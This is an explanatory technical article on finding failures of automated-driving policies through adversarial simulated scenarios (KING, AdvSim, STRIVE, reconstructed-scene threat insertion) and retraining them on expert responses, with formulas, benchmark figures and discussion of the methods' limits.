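# Retraining a driving policy on expert responses to failures found by adversarial search

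## Why dangerous situations are missing from training data, and how the loop supplies them

A driving policy is the learned program in an automated car that turns sensor data into a planned path or control commands. Most driving policies learn by copying recordings of an expert, which contain few near-crashes. Developers can use a simulator to supply more of these situations. A search procedure arranges simulated traffic until the policy crashes, an expert driver (a person or an algorithm) shows what the car should have done, and the developers retrain the policy on that response. The search then starts again with the retrained policy. The ego vehicle is the car the policy drives, and a scenario is a road layout, a starting state and the behaviour of the other road users over several seconds.

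### What a driving policy takes in and how it learns

Each example in *WOD-E2E*, the dataset that Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released for the robotaxi company Waymo, contains video from eight cameras around the car, a route command (go straight, left or right) and the car's motion over the past four seconds. From these, a policy learns to predict the car's path over the next five seconds, as a list of points a quarter of a second apart. SimLingo, a research policy, uses only a single front camera. It plans ten points that set the path and ten that set the speed along it, and conventional controllers convert these into steering, throttle and brake (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026, *RoG-DAgger*).

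*A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training from the Perspectives of Data* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) traces end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor input directly into control commands, to ALVINN in the late 1980s and Nvidia's later DAVE-2. Both systems handled unusual situations poorly.

Imitation learning is supervised learning in which the policy reproduces an expert's actions or paths. A survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, writes the task as

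$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big)$$

where $o_i$ is a recorded observation, $y_i$ is the expert's action or path from that point, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures how far the policy's output lies from the expert's. For SimLingo, $L$ adds up the absolute differences between the planned points and the expert's points. Every frame counts equally in the average, so a second of waiting at a red light weighs as much as the second before a crash. Nor does the formula contain any term for collisions. A plan that strays half a metre towards an empty verge and one that strays half a metre towards a cyclist incur the same loss.

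### Near-collisions are rare in recorded driving

At Waymo, Xu and colleagues ran an automatic filter over 6,391,012 miles of driving logs to find difficult situations such as cut-ins, animals or furniture on the road, and construction zones. The filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then rejected about 70% of those, leaving about 0.03% of the original mileage. A construction zone can qualify even if nobody comes close to crashing, so near-collisions presumably make up an even smaller share.

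How rare dangerous situations are depends on the definition. In nuScenes, a widely used set of urban recordings from Boston and Singapore, *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) classes 2.1% of the possible interactions as safety-critical and finds just 41 such pairs of road users in the part reserved for validation. *SinD 2.0* (2026) applies a 3-second threshold to the same recordings and counts 1,486 events, more than 300 an hour. City traffic is evidently full of moments that count as critical under a generous definition but that drivers resolve without much effort. The recordings lack the last second or so before an impact, which is where a policy would have to learn hard braking.

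More data of the same kind helps less than one might hope. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give a mathematical reason. Each training step estimates the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the parameters, by averaging over a batch of examples. Let $p$ be the probability that an example is safety-critical, $\tilde{\mu}$ the estimate from the whole batch, and $\hat{\mu}$ the same average with the contributions of ordinary examples set to zero. Liu and Feng assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, and that the squared size of a contribution is unrelated to whether the example is dangerous. Both estimates then have the correct mean, and for every parameter

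$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde{\mu})\ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

If $p$ is Waymo's 0.03%, the factor is about 3,300. I would not read that figure as a measurement of any real training run, because the assumptions behind it don't fit together well.

The zero-average condition describes a policy that has already mastered ordinary driving, whereas Liu and Feng expect the condition on size to hold best at the start of training. They present both as conveniences for the theory. Even without these conditions, noise from the ordinary frames obscures the few dangerous ones. The problem also gets worse as the policy becomes safer, because it meets fewer dangerous events and its own logs contain less to learn from.

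### The policy's own errors lead to states the expert never visited

If a policy drifts twenty centimetres towards the kerb, its next camera image comes from a position that no expert occupied. It then plans slightly worse and drifts further. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the policy meets in use is called distribution shift, and here the policy's own driving causes it.

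*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the effect at junctions by checking whether a model's plan, two seconds ahead, stayed within a one-metre corridor around a human driver's path. The plan left the corridor in 2–3% of frames when it started from positions on the human drive, and in 12% when it started from positions the model had reached by itself. Turning the car by just 4° at the junction entry made the same model fail 3 of 17 turns that it otherwise passed, and a different model fail 14 of 44. Shifting the car sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

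In SimLingo's case, the drift and the shortage of near-collisions are connected. Zhong and colleagues compared time-to-collision, the number of seconds left before an impact, in SimLingo's training data and in its own simulated driving. Very low values are rare in the training data but common when the policy drives. Of the 68 failures they analysed, 53 involved a collision. The expert is good at avoiding near-collisions, so its recordings give the policy little guidance for situations that the policy's own driving often creates.

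### Simulators, and open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

A driving simulator computes how the ego vehicle and other road users move, and it can stage crashes without hurting anyone. CARLA and MetaDrive render virtual sensor data, while nuPlan and Waymax use data from real vehicles, according to *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025). Newer simulators such as HUGSIM, AlpaSim and Odyssey reconstruct photorealistic scenes from real recordings. A simulator also stores the exact position and speed of every object. An algorithm that drives using this true state, which the policy cannot see, is called a privileged expert.

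Open-loop evaluation scores a policy's planned paths on fixed recordings, so the plan does not affect the next frame. In closed-loop evaluation, the simulator carries out the policy's action, and the next observation depends on it. Open-loop collision rate is therefore the share of planned paths that would hit something, while closed-loop collision rate is the share of test runs that end in a collision. Open-loop tests are easy to run and reproduce, but Yang and colleagues treat their scores as auxiliary because they cannot capture accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

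Driving models can plan well from recorded frames and still fail often in closed loop. In NAVSIM, a popular benchmark, a model plans four seconds of driving from a recorded frame, and the benchmark checks the plan in traffic that does not react. Gao and colleagues tested four leading models on turns. In NAVSIM, 86–95% of their plans succeeded. In closed loop, the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. *Lao Siji* (2026), a study of retraining in AlpaSim, also finds that near-human NAVSIM scores only weakly reflect closed-loop driving. Any claim that a policy has become safer therefore has to be tested in closed loop.

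### The loop, followed through one cut-in

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The ego vehicle travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), and another car is about to move into its lane.

1. **Search.** An optimiser varies the scenario's parameters, here the gap and the speed at which the other car cuts in, and looks for values that make the policy fail. This is adversarial scenario search. It finds a cut-in 12 metres ahead at 12 metres per second. The policy does not brake, the gap closes at 8 metres per second, and the cars collide after 1.5 seconds.
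2. **Expert response.** The simulator returns to the moment of the cut-in and an expert drives instead. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the ego vehicle matches the other car's speed in 1.3 seconds and uses up 5.3 metres of the gap. The expert avoids the crash if it starts braking within about 0.8 seconds, so the scenario is solvable: some feasible response prevents the collision. Had the optimiser placed the other car 5 metres ahead, braking at this rate would have come too late from the outset.
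3. **Supervised retraining.** The observation (images of a car halfway across the lane marking, a speed of 20 metres per second, the command to go straight) and the expert's path form a new training pair. One second ahead, the policy's plan puts the car 20 metres down the road and the expert's path puts it at 17. That three-metre difference enters the loss. Developers usually mix such critical data with regular data, meaning expert driving in ordinary traffic, to limit forgetting, the loss of earlier ability through training on new data.
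4. **Renewed search.** The optimiser runs against the retrained policy. Perhaps the policy now brakes for cars from the left and still ignores those from the right, and the next training pairs come from there.

A recorded human path is a good label only for the traffic in which the driver took it, so inserting an aggressive car into a real recording creates a scenario that needs a new expert response. HUGSIM provides evidence for this. In a quarter of its scenarios, the simulator steers a vehicle into the ego vehicle. When Gao and colleagues replayed the recorded human drives there, without any reaction to the inserted traffic, the score was 0.88 without the inserted vehicles and 0.15 with them.

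In one case from Zhong and colleagues, the driving policy SimLingo approaches a junction while a fire truck, already visible, crosses from the side. The original policy keeps accelerating and hits the truck. Zhong and colleagues suspect that its training data contained mostly successful crossings and no corrections for this kind of hazard. After retraining on expert responses, the policy brakes, moves left and avoids the collision. The researchers found failures by letting the policy drive preset routes, without adversarial search, so the case is evidence only for retraining on expert responses.

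### The 2019 paper

The loop goes back to Abeysirigoonawardena, Shkurti and Dudek's *Generating Adversarial Self-Driving Scenarios in High-Fidelity Simulators* (ICRA 2019). They found adversarial scenarios with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to choose the next one, and then fine-tuned the policy on them by imitation learning from images. They cite estimates that demonstrating safety with statistical significance through road testing would take hundreds of millions of miles, or decades at the fleet sizes then projected. They therefore proposed simulated scenarios as a complement to road testing that gives a preliminary assessment.

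An obvious worry was that failures found in simulation might not carry over to a real car. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) later searched for adversarial scenarios in a learned copy of a scene. The scenarios they found transferred to other simulated environments and to real ones, as long as the copy was similar enough to the environment where they were used.

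### Where the loop stands among methods of post-training

Post-training, in the sense of Yang and colleagues, is any refinement of an imitation-learned policy with supervision beyond the original demonstrations. They sort the methods by the signal that the policy receives:

| Family | Signal | Changes the policy's parameters? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A teacher's action or path for each observation | Yes |
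| Preference-based alignment | A better and a worse path for the same observation | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | A numerical reward for sampled driving | Yes |
| Test-time refinement | A score that selects among candidate plans | No |

The loop is a form of distillation in which the expert is the teacher and the search chooses which observations the expert labels. Its advantage over reinforcement learning is clearest when the policy never samples the right response. Imitation-trained policies tend to stay close to their demonstrations, and reinforcement learning cannot strengthen a manoeuvre that is never sampled. If every sampled attempt at the cut-in ends in the same crash, the rewards are nearly equal and the update carries little information. Test-time refinement has the same weakness, since it can only choose among the plans it is given. An expert path supplies the missing braking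 directly. However, the method needs an expert who is right in an emergency, and with a single label per observation, the data can't show that changing lanes might have been as good as braking. Preference comparisons handle that ambiguity better.

Developers already train on near-misses and on takeovers, in which an expert takes control from the policy. Yang and colleagues write in their survey that developers mostly use such data as a fixed set for one round of training. They call a systematic feedback loop an open problem. Such a loop would expose failures, convert them into supervision, and retest the refined policy on the same types of hard case.

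How the policy gets into the situations that the expert labels also matters. Gao and colleagues retrained a lane-keeping model with DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which an expert labels the states that the policy reaches by its own driving. Without those samples, the share of turns passed fell by 9 to 15 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. They then deliberately pushed the car off its line and trained the model on the recovery. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, against 14 for a control trained for equally long without new data, but it became no better at the turns it drove unaided. An adversarial scenario partly resembles both methods, since another car forces the situation and the policy's own response completes the crash.

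## Searching for scenarios in which the policy fails

In the cut-in example, the optimiser adjusted two numbers, the gap and the other car's speed, so a few hundred trials would have covered the useful combinations. Published searches adjust hundreds of numbers, or millions if they also repaint objects, and every trial requires a simulated drive. The number of failures they find depends on what they are allowed to vary, how they score a trial, what counts as plausible traffic, how the optimiser picks the next trial and when it stops.

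### The parts of a search

The smallest search spaces contain only starting conditions, such as where another car begins and how fast it is going. Larger ones add that car's actions, usually a steering and an acceleration command for each time step. *Dynasto* (2026) searches both. It trains an adversarial driver by reinforcement learning, then runs a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most successful candidates, over the starting conditions. In HighwayEnv, a simplified motorway simulator, it found over 22% more failure patterns than the baselines. Other searches insert objects into a scene or change how existing objects look.

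A score that records only whether a crash occurred is the same for every scenario without one, so it cannot guide an optimiser towards the first crash. Most objectives therefore include a graded quantity that the optimiser can reduce step by step, often the distance between the ego vehicle and another car.

Without further limits, a search can most easily shrink that distance by making a car leap sideways into the ego vehicle. Searches prevent this with a model of how cars move and penalties for leaving the road, but these limits can still allow implausible motion. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes 9.43 metres per second squared, a figure from published braking tests, as the highest plausible acceleration for a car. Peak acceleration exceeded this threshold for 41.9% of the adversarial vehicles in scenarios from Challenger, an earlier generator, and for 3.3% in RiskStage's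 own scenarios.

The search usually ends at the first crash, when the computing budget runs out, or when further trials stop improving the score.

### KING: gradients through the other cars' motion

*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) presents a search of this kind for the CARLA simulator. Its main target was AIM-BEV, an imitation-trained planner whose input is a top-down grid showing the road, lanes and vehicles. Each scenario lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps. One, two or four other vehicles start on ordinary routes that pass close to the ego vehicle's, and the search alters their steering and throttle at every step. With four vehicles, it has 640 control values to adjust.

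The search minimises a cost with three terms:

$$C = \phi_{col}^{ego} + \lambda\,\phi_{col}^{adv} + \gamma\,\phi_{dev}^{adv}$$

The weights $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the second and third terms count. The first term draws an adversary towards the ego vehicle:

$$\phi_{col}^{ego} = \min_{i}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} d(s_t^0, s_t^i)$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the outlines of the ego vehicle (number 0) and adversary $i$ at time $t$. The formula averages the gap over the whole drive and uses only the adversary with the smallest average, so that the others have no reason to abandon their routes. The second term keeps adversaries apart:

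$$\phi_{col}^{adv} = -\min\Big(\min_{i,j,t} d(s_t^i, s_t^j),\ \tau\Big)$$

The second term applies only when two adversaries come within the safety margin $\tau$ of each other. The third term penalizes an adversary more as it nears the edge of the drivable area.

The first term measures the average gap to the ego vehicle, so a car that tails it at five metres for the whole drive gets a lower value than one that comes from far away and hits it. A separate check on the vehicles' outlines detects a collision and ends the search successfully. A simulated run fails if an adversary leaves the road or hits another adversary.

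To turn commands into motion, KING uses a kinematic bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into another. In a simple version, a car at position $(x, y)$ with heading $\psi$, speed $v$ and wheelbase $L$ moves as follows under steering angle $\delta$ and acceleration $a$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t\cos\psi_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v_t\sin\psi_t\,\Delta t$$

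$$\psi_{t+1} = \psi_t + \frac{v_t}{L}\tan\delta_t\,\Delta t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t$$

A car in this model cannot slide sideways. The equations are also differentiable, so the optimiser can compute how a small change in one command changes the car's later position. If a car with a 2.8-metre wheelbase is travelling at 10 metres per second, steering by 0.05 radians (about 3°) for a single quarter-second step changes its heading by about 0.045 radians, which puts it roughly 90 centimetres to the side two seconds later. If the ego vehicle will be on that side, the gradient of the cost pushes the optimiser towards more of that steering.

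The full gradient also has to account for the ego vehicle's reaction. If $u$ is one command to adversary $i$, then

$$\frac{dC}{du} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^i}\,\frac{ds^i}{du}}_{\text{direct path}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial C}{\partial s^0}\,\frac{ds^0}{du}}_{\text{indirect path}}$$

where $s^i$ and $s^0$ stand for the later states of the adversary and the ego vehicle. The direct path needs only the bicycle model. The indirect path runs through the renderer and the policy network: the adversary moves, the ego vehicle's next observation changes, and the policy plans something else. KING computes the direct path and drops the indirect one.

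This works because KING ignores the policy's reaction only when it computes the gradient. After every update, it simulates the whole drive again with the real policy. If the ego vehicle brakes for the altered car, KING computes the next gradient from the path that includes the braking. Ignoring the reaction in the gradient also lets KING attack policies whose sensor images come from a non-differentiable renderer. TransFuser, which drives from a camera and a LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances), crashed in about 80% of scenarios with four adversaries.

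Hanselmann and colleagues support the shortcut with experimental results but offer no proof. An iteration took 3.27 seconds with both paths and 1.90 seconds with the direct path alone, so 180 seconds allows about 55 iterations instead of 95. The search with both paths found fewer collisions in that time. The indirect path may still hold useful information, and they suspect that it becomes more important as policies become more robust.

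### Finding no failure partly measures the searcher

Hanselmann and colleagues compared the search methods on 80 routes at three traffic densities (240 settings), giving each method 180 GPU-seconds per route. They counted a search as successful only if the adversaries stayed on the road and did not hit each other.

| Search method | 1 vehicle | 2 vehicles | 4 vehicles | Overall | GPU-seconds to reach 50% |
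|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING, direct path | 86.3% | 82.5% | 78.8% | 82.5% | 7.8 |
| KING, both paths | 78.8% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 75.8% | 16.1 |
| CMA-ES | 67.5% | 75.0% | 62.5% | 68.3% | 8.2 |
| Random search | 62.5% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 66.7% | 9.7 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8% | 68.8% | 63.8% | 65.0% | 14.3 |
| SimBA | 60.0% | 71.3% | 61.3% | 64.2% | 15.8 |
| Bandit-TD | 37.5% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 29.6% | not reached |

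The five methods below KING are black-box optimisers, which use only the score of each trial. CMA-ES samples a set of candidates, then shifts its sampling towards the best ones. SimBA takes random steps and keeps those that improve the score, and Bandit-TD estimates a gradient from small differences in score.

In the easier half of the settings, every method except Bandit-TD found collisions within about 16 seconds. Random search did nearly as well as CMA-ES overall. The methods differed in the harder half. KING found collisions in 198 of the 240 settings and CMA-ES in 164, so at least 34 of the 76 settings where CMA-ES found no collision did contain one. A developer using only Bandit-TD would have concluded that the planner avoids collisions in 70% of the settings.

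The planner may be safe in the 42 settings where KING found no failures, or a better search might find some. A fixed list of tests can be even more misleading. The planner collided on only 17.5% of routes in CARLA's hand-written scenarios at busy junctions.

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence from a different simulator, comparing several searches for failures of one planner, P3, which drives from LiDAR data. P3's plans collided in 8.5% of the original scenarios. In the altered scenarios, the rate ranged from 14.6% with Bandit-TD to 28.5% with Bayesian optimisation. Bayesian optimisation needed only 75 trials, while a genetic algorithm used 1,600 to reach 23.3%. The objective mattered as much as the optimiser. One objective, taken from the 2019 paper on Bayesian search, was based on the closest distance to the ego vehicle and produced collisions in 13.5% of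 scenarios. Wang and colleagues' own objective produced them in 32.0%.

Bayesian optimisation performed best in that comparison but worse than random search in CARLA. Wang and colleagues attribute its success to their small search space and to a score that changes abruptly, which makes estimated gradients unreliable. A ranking of optimisers therefore applies only to the search space and score used to produce it, and a developer who moves to another simulator has to repeat the comparison.

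Wang and colleagues tested the same planner against different numbers of adversarial vehicles. The collision rate rose from 32.0% with one vehicle to 33.5% with two, then fell to 26.9% with five. Adding vehicles cannot make the true worst case less severe, because the extra vehicles can simply keep to their recorded paths. The fall must therefore come from the search. Wang and colleagues suspect that their finite sample of trajectories for each vehicle contained too few plausible combinations.

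If a search finds fewer crashes after retraining, the policy may have improved, or its remaining failures may have become harder for that particular optimiser to find.

### Editing LiDAR recordings to test the whole driving system

KING mainly attacked a policy that received the true positions of other vehicles. Wang and colleagues wanted to include failures of perception, such as a pedestrian hidden behind a bus. They took a six-second stretch with close interaction from each of 5,000 real driving logs from North American cities. The search can shift another vehicle's starting position, heading and speed within bounds, and change its acceleration and the curvature of its path at each step. It then replaces the resulting trajectory with the nearest one from a set of trajectories that avoid all other road users and the human driver's recorded path.

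AdvSim edits the LiDAR data to match the vehicle's new motion. It first deletes the laser returns from the vehicle's old position and fills the gap with simulated background. It then inserts simulated returns at the new position and removes any returns the vehicle would now block. The entire driving system, from object detection to planning, runs on the edited data.

The objective is the sum of the planned path's deviation from the human driver's path, a collision penalty and, optionally, penalties for traffic violations and uncomfortable driving. Wang and colleagues usually left out the optional penalties because including them reduced the number of collisions found. Their search runs a fixed number of trials and keeps the scenario with the highest score.

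Across the four driving systems tested, 25–42% of plans collided within five seconds in the altered scenarios, compared with 9–20% in the originals. Some of the crashes involved road users whom the search had not touched. In one, the search changed the movement of a bus so that it blocked the system's view of a pedestrian at a crossing, and the system hit the pedestrian. A search that gives the policy every road user's true position cannot find crashes caused by an obstructed view.

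However, the tests were open-loop, and each system produced a single five-second plan from one second of LiDAR data. Some of those plans would probably not have led to a crash if the car could have planned again after half a second.

Many of the failures were also specific to one system. P3 collided in 6.8% of the scenarios that Wang and colleagues had found against a simple imitation-learning model, slightly less than its 8.5% on the original recordings. Scenarios found against P3 transferred far better, with the other three systems colliding in 22–26% of them. Adversarial scenarios collected against an older, weaker policy may therefore be a poor test of its successor.

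### Changing what objects look like

In their 2023 work on neural rendering, Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues attacked the policy through its camera, without changing the traffic. They used images of a CARLA junction to train a neural radiance field, a network that learns from photographs of a place to reproduce it from any viewpoint. They inserted two small cars and three fire hydrants into this copy of the junction, then optimised the objects' colours and positions. The colours of a single hydrant take about five million numbers to describe, too many for Bayesian optimisation.

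The objective is the ego vehicle's total deviation from the centre of the road over the drive. A repainted hydrant can affect the car only through the images the policy receives, so this search needs the gradient through the renderer and the policy, which KING leaves out. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues kept memory use manageable with the adjoint method, which works backwards along the drive and avoids storing every intermediate result. They ignored how an earlier swerve changes the camera's later viewpoint, because including this effect made the objective too jagged to optimise.

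They then placed the optimised objects in the original CARLA junction without further adjustment:

| Manoeuvre | Undisturbed | Attack in the copy | Same attack in CARLA | Random colours and positions in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
| Left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |

The numbers are summed deviations, so only their ratios are informative. Roughly 30–45% of the additional deviation relative to undisturbed driving remained after the move from the copy to CARLA. Random changes had little effect in CARLA.

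The test outside simulation used a small radio-controlled car on an indoor track. When software pasted the optimised pattern into the live camera image, the car's deviation rose from 48 to 248, more than the 157 in the copy of the room. When a monitor beside the track displayed the pattern, the deviation averaged only 76, with a standard deviation of 48 over repeated attacks. The car occasionally left the track in these attacks, but never did so with random patterns.

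The evidence for transfer to the real world is thus strong for a real car with a digitally altered image and much weaker for a physical object in the room. Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues suspect that the monitor changed how the pattern looked. Their cars also drove at constant speed and controlled only the steering, so the experiments provide little evidence on whether a staged cut-in would work against a full-sized vehicle. In a preliminary test, the researchers retrained the CARLA policy on drives past the optimised objects, and its deviation near those same objects fell to roughly the undisturbed level.

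### Placing threats in reconstructed streets

Several methods from 2026 start from real camera recordings and add a threat. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) reconstructed 53 scenes from nuScenes using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, translucent coloured blobs. Each vehicle has its own blobs, so software can move the vehicle and render the scene again.

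The procedure first picks a conflict point 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the recorded car's path. It then samples starting positions on the connected road surface and keeps those from which a car could reach the conflict point in time. It excludes approaches from behind because they do not require the ego vehicle to swerve or brake.

The method next needs a vehicle to pose the threat. A parked car that the cameras filmed only from the rear will look malformed when it approaches head-on. Theocharous and colleagues therefore record which of eight directions the cameras filmed each vehicle from, and choose a vehicle whose filmed sides suit the planned encounter.

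The Hybrid A* path planner, which accounts for a car's turning circle, plans a route from the threat vehicle's start to the conflict point. If it finds no route, the vehicle can stand in the road as an obstacle. For a moving threat, the procedure adjusts the timing so that both cars reach the conflict point at the same time. For example, if the recorded car gets there after 8 seconds and the threat's route is 50 metres long, the threat must average 22.5 km/h, which is within the permitted range of 15–30 km/h.

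Theocharous and colleagues made 1,060 attempts, 20 per scene:

| Stage | Scenarios left |
|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,060 |
| Feasible threat trajectory | 979 |
| Selected for variety | 259 |
| Accepted after quality control | 188 |

The largest cut was deliberate, since many feasible threats resembled each other. Quality control included some inspection by eye and a check that the planners' own object detectors could still pick up the inserted vehicle. In a sample of 20 scenarios, two planners detected it in 95–96% of unobstructed views between 5 and 35 metres, but in only 65–72% beyond 25 metres. Some late reactions to these threats may therefore come from imperfect images.

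Reconstruction takes the most time, at a median of 59 minutes per scene. Each additional scenario in a reconstructed scene takes about 2.8 minutes, mostly to repair flaws in the images. With 3.5 accepted scenarios per scene, the average total time is about 19.5 minutes per scenario, and it would fall below nine minutes with ten per scene.

Xie and colleagues avoid most of the reconstruction time by using a network that produces the blobs directly from the images, in 22 seconds per scene. Their method inserts a car from a library, scores its possible starting states by how well they fit the road and nearby traffic, and generates paths for it with a diffusion model, which refines random noise into trajectories. The search favours paths that hit the recorded car but leave it some way to avoid the collision. Producing a valid scenario takes 112 seconds on average, and the method found at least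 one in 119 of 150 scenes.

The starting state strongly affects how many conflicts the search finds. In 150 attempts with the same path search, legal starting states chosen without regard to the scene led to 66 conflicts, while those chosen by score led to 105.

Both methods aim the threat at the recorded drive, regardless of what the policy under test does. A policy that drives a little more slowly than the human did may therefore pass the conflict point after the threat has gone. Xie and colleagues tested three driving models that they had not yet trained on such threats. On the test set with inserted cars, most planned paths avoided a collision, but about a fifth did not, compared with roughly 2% on the original scenes.

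### Searching against a copy of the planner

Searching for scenarios in which a particular policy fails takes a lot of compute when every trial requires photorealistic video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) reports that one 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes 1.4 GPU-hours. Fifty scenes with about sixty trials each would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours.

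The researchers replaced the policy with a stand-in that needs less computation. It keeps the part of the network that plans the path, with its parameters frozen, and feeds it through a small adapter that takes the true positions of road users as input instead of images. They trained the adapter to reproduce what the planning part normally receives from the cameras. Gradients can then pass through the planner's reaction as well as through the bicycle model, which makes it computationally practical to include the indirect path that KING leaves out. The search took about 30 GPU-hours per planner, and rendering the 50 finished scenes took another 70.

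The objective draws the attacker towards the path the stand-in plans, and a timing term makes both vehicles reach the meeting point at the same time. Other terms keep the attacker on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic steering, acceleration and jerk. To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the search sorts attacks into a grid of 25 cells by approach angle and time gap at contact, and keeps the closest attack in each cell. It runs at most 60 optimisations per scene and stops after 15 without improvement.

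On ordinary nuScenes recordings, 60–67% of the collisions the stand-in predicted also occurred with the real planner, and it missed nearly half of the real planner's collisions. On the finished attack scenes, the real planners crashed in 32 of 50 and 26 of 50, so more than 40% of the attacks overall were not actual failures. The search also missed an unknown number of actual failures.

### What the search spaces leave out

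An optimiser can find only what its search space contains. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) observes that users generally choose the parameters themselves, without drawing on crash records. Nearly all of the searches above vary the movement of cars:

| Source | The search varies | Outside the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hanselmann and colleagues | Steering and throttle of up to four vehicles | Pedestrians, road layout |
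| Wang and colleagues | Starting states and paths of up to five vehicles | Changes to pedestrians' recorded movements |
| Abeysirigoonawardena and colleagues | Colours and positions of inserted objects | Moving traffic, the ego vehicle's speed |
| Theocharous and colleagues | Choice, path and timing of one vehicle | Pedestrians as threats, approaches from behind |
| Xie and colleagues | Start and path of one inserted car | Reactions by surrounding traffic |
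| Seyam and colleagues | Steering and acceleration of one vehicle | Pedestrians and cyclists, a second attacker |

None of these searches covers road closures for construction, smeared camera lenses or LiDAR failures, so a policy could pass all of them and still fail in those conditions.

A search that leaves out perception seems to miss few failures when the threat is a plainly visible car. In NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark of staged collisions, Seyam and colleagues found that the planner DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its crashes, so the fault usually lay in planning rather than detection. But the benchmark stages only stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles, so this figure cannot be extended to a child who steps out from behind a van.

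Simulators can already stage some of the missing situations. Baidu's *Apollo World* (2026) generates camera and LiDAR data for the same software that drives the company's robotaxis, while other simulated road users react to what the car does. In three of its examples, the software brakes for a dog crossing the road, a fallen traffic cone revealed when the car ahead steers around it, and a two-wheeler whose rider backs up as the robotaxi approaches. These are staged demonstrations, and an adversarial search over the dog's path or the cone's position would be a natural next step.

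## Obtaining a correct response from an expert

A successful search finds a crash. To turn it into training data, developers need an example of the ego vehicle driving safely through the same traffic. For some crashes this is impossible, because the search left the ego vehicle no way to avoid the collision. For the others, the quality of the label depends on the expert, which may also crash, react to a car that the policy cannot see, or take control too late to prevent the crash.

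### Filtering out unavoidable crashes

When a scenario offers no way to avoid a collision, imitation learning can only copy an expert braking into one. According to *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026), such scenarios push a policy trained by reinforcement learning towards excessive caution, since every action earns about the same large penalty.

The simplest safeguard is to filter the scenarios after the search. Hanselmann and colleagues gave KING's crashes to a rule-based privileged expert and kept only the scenarios it could drive through safely. With four adversarial vehicles, around 20% of scenarios had no safe alternative, for both AIM-BEV and TransFuser. About 300 scenarios against AIM-BEV passed the filter and were used in the retraining experiment.

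An expert can pass the filter without having to evade the adversarial vehicles. These vehicles repeat the fixed movements that the search found against the old policy, so a different overall driving style can be enough to avoid a collision, as Hanselmann and colleagues note. For example, if the expert enters the junction two seconds later than the policy did, the attacker may already be gone, and the expert's drive, though safe, then contains no emergency for the policy to learn from.

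*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion et al.) replaces the rule-based driver with a second optimisation. Its system, STRIVE, uses a neural network that has learned from recordings how traffic moves. The network represents each vehicle's future motion by a latent vector, a short list of numbers, and estimates how likely that vector is in real traffic. The adversarial search starts from a real scene and changes the other vehicles' vectors until one of them hits the ego vehicle, which is driven by the planner under test. The search also keeps adjusting the ego vehicle's vector to match the path the planner actually drives.

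STRIVE looks for a solution by reversing the goals. The other vehicles' vectors must preserve the attack, while the ego vehicle's vector changes to avoid the collision and remain likely. Rempe and colleagues discard the scenario if this fails, for example when several cars squeeze the ego vehicle at once.

The attack alone takes six to seven minutes for a ten-vehicle scene, and every discarded scenario wastes that time. STRIVE may also discard some solvable scenarios because its optimisation favours likely motion. The network's training data contained no collisions and presumably few violent swerves, so the optimisation may miss an escape that requires one. Rempe and colleagues used the solvable scenarios to tune the settings of a rule-based planner, so they did not test the solutions as labels for imitation learning.

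Wang and colleagues' AdvSim doesn't need to filter out unsolvable scenarios, because its attacks always miss the human driver's recorded path, which therefore remains a solution. However, this restriction excludes every attack on that path, including those that an attentive driver could easily avoid.

### Building solvability into the search

Xie and colleagues check for a way out while the search is still running. Their generator, RiskStage, rates each candidate path for the inserted car partly by the following score, where lower is better:

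$$s = (1-c)(1+\tilde d) + \gamma\,c\,(1-f)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the inserted car hits the ego vehicle on its recorded drive and 0 if it misses. The variable $\tilde d$ is the closest distance between the two, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $f$ is 1 if the ego vehicle can feasibly avoid the collision. Xie and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 3. An avoidable collision then scores 0, a near miss slightly more than 1, a wide miss up to 2, and an unavoidable collision 3, so the search ranks an unavoidable collision as worse than even a wide miss.

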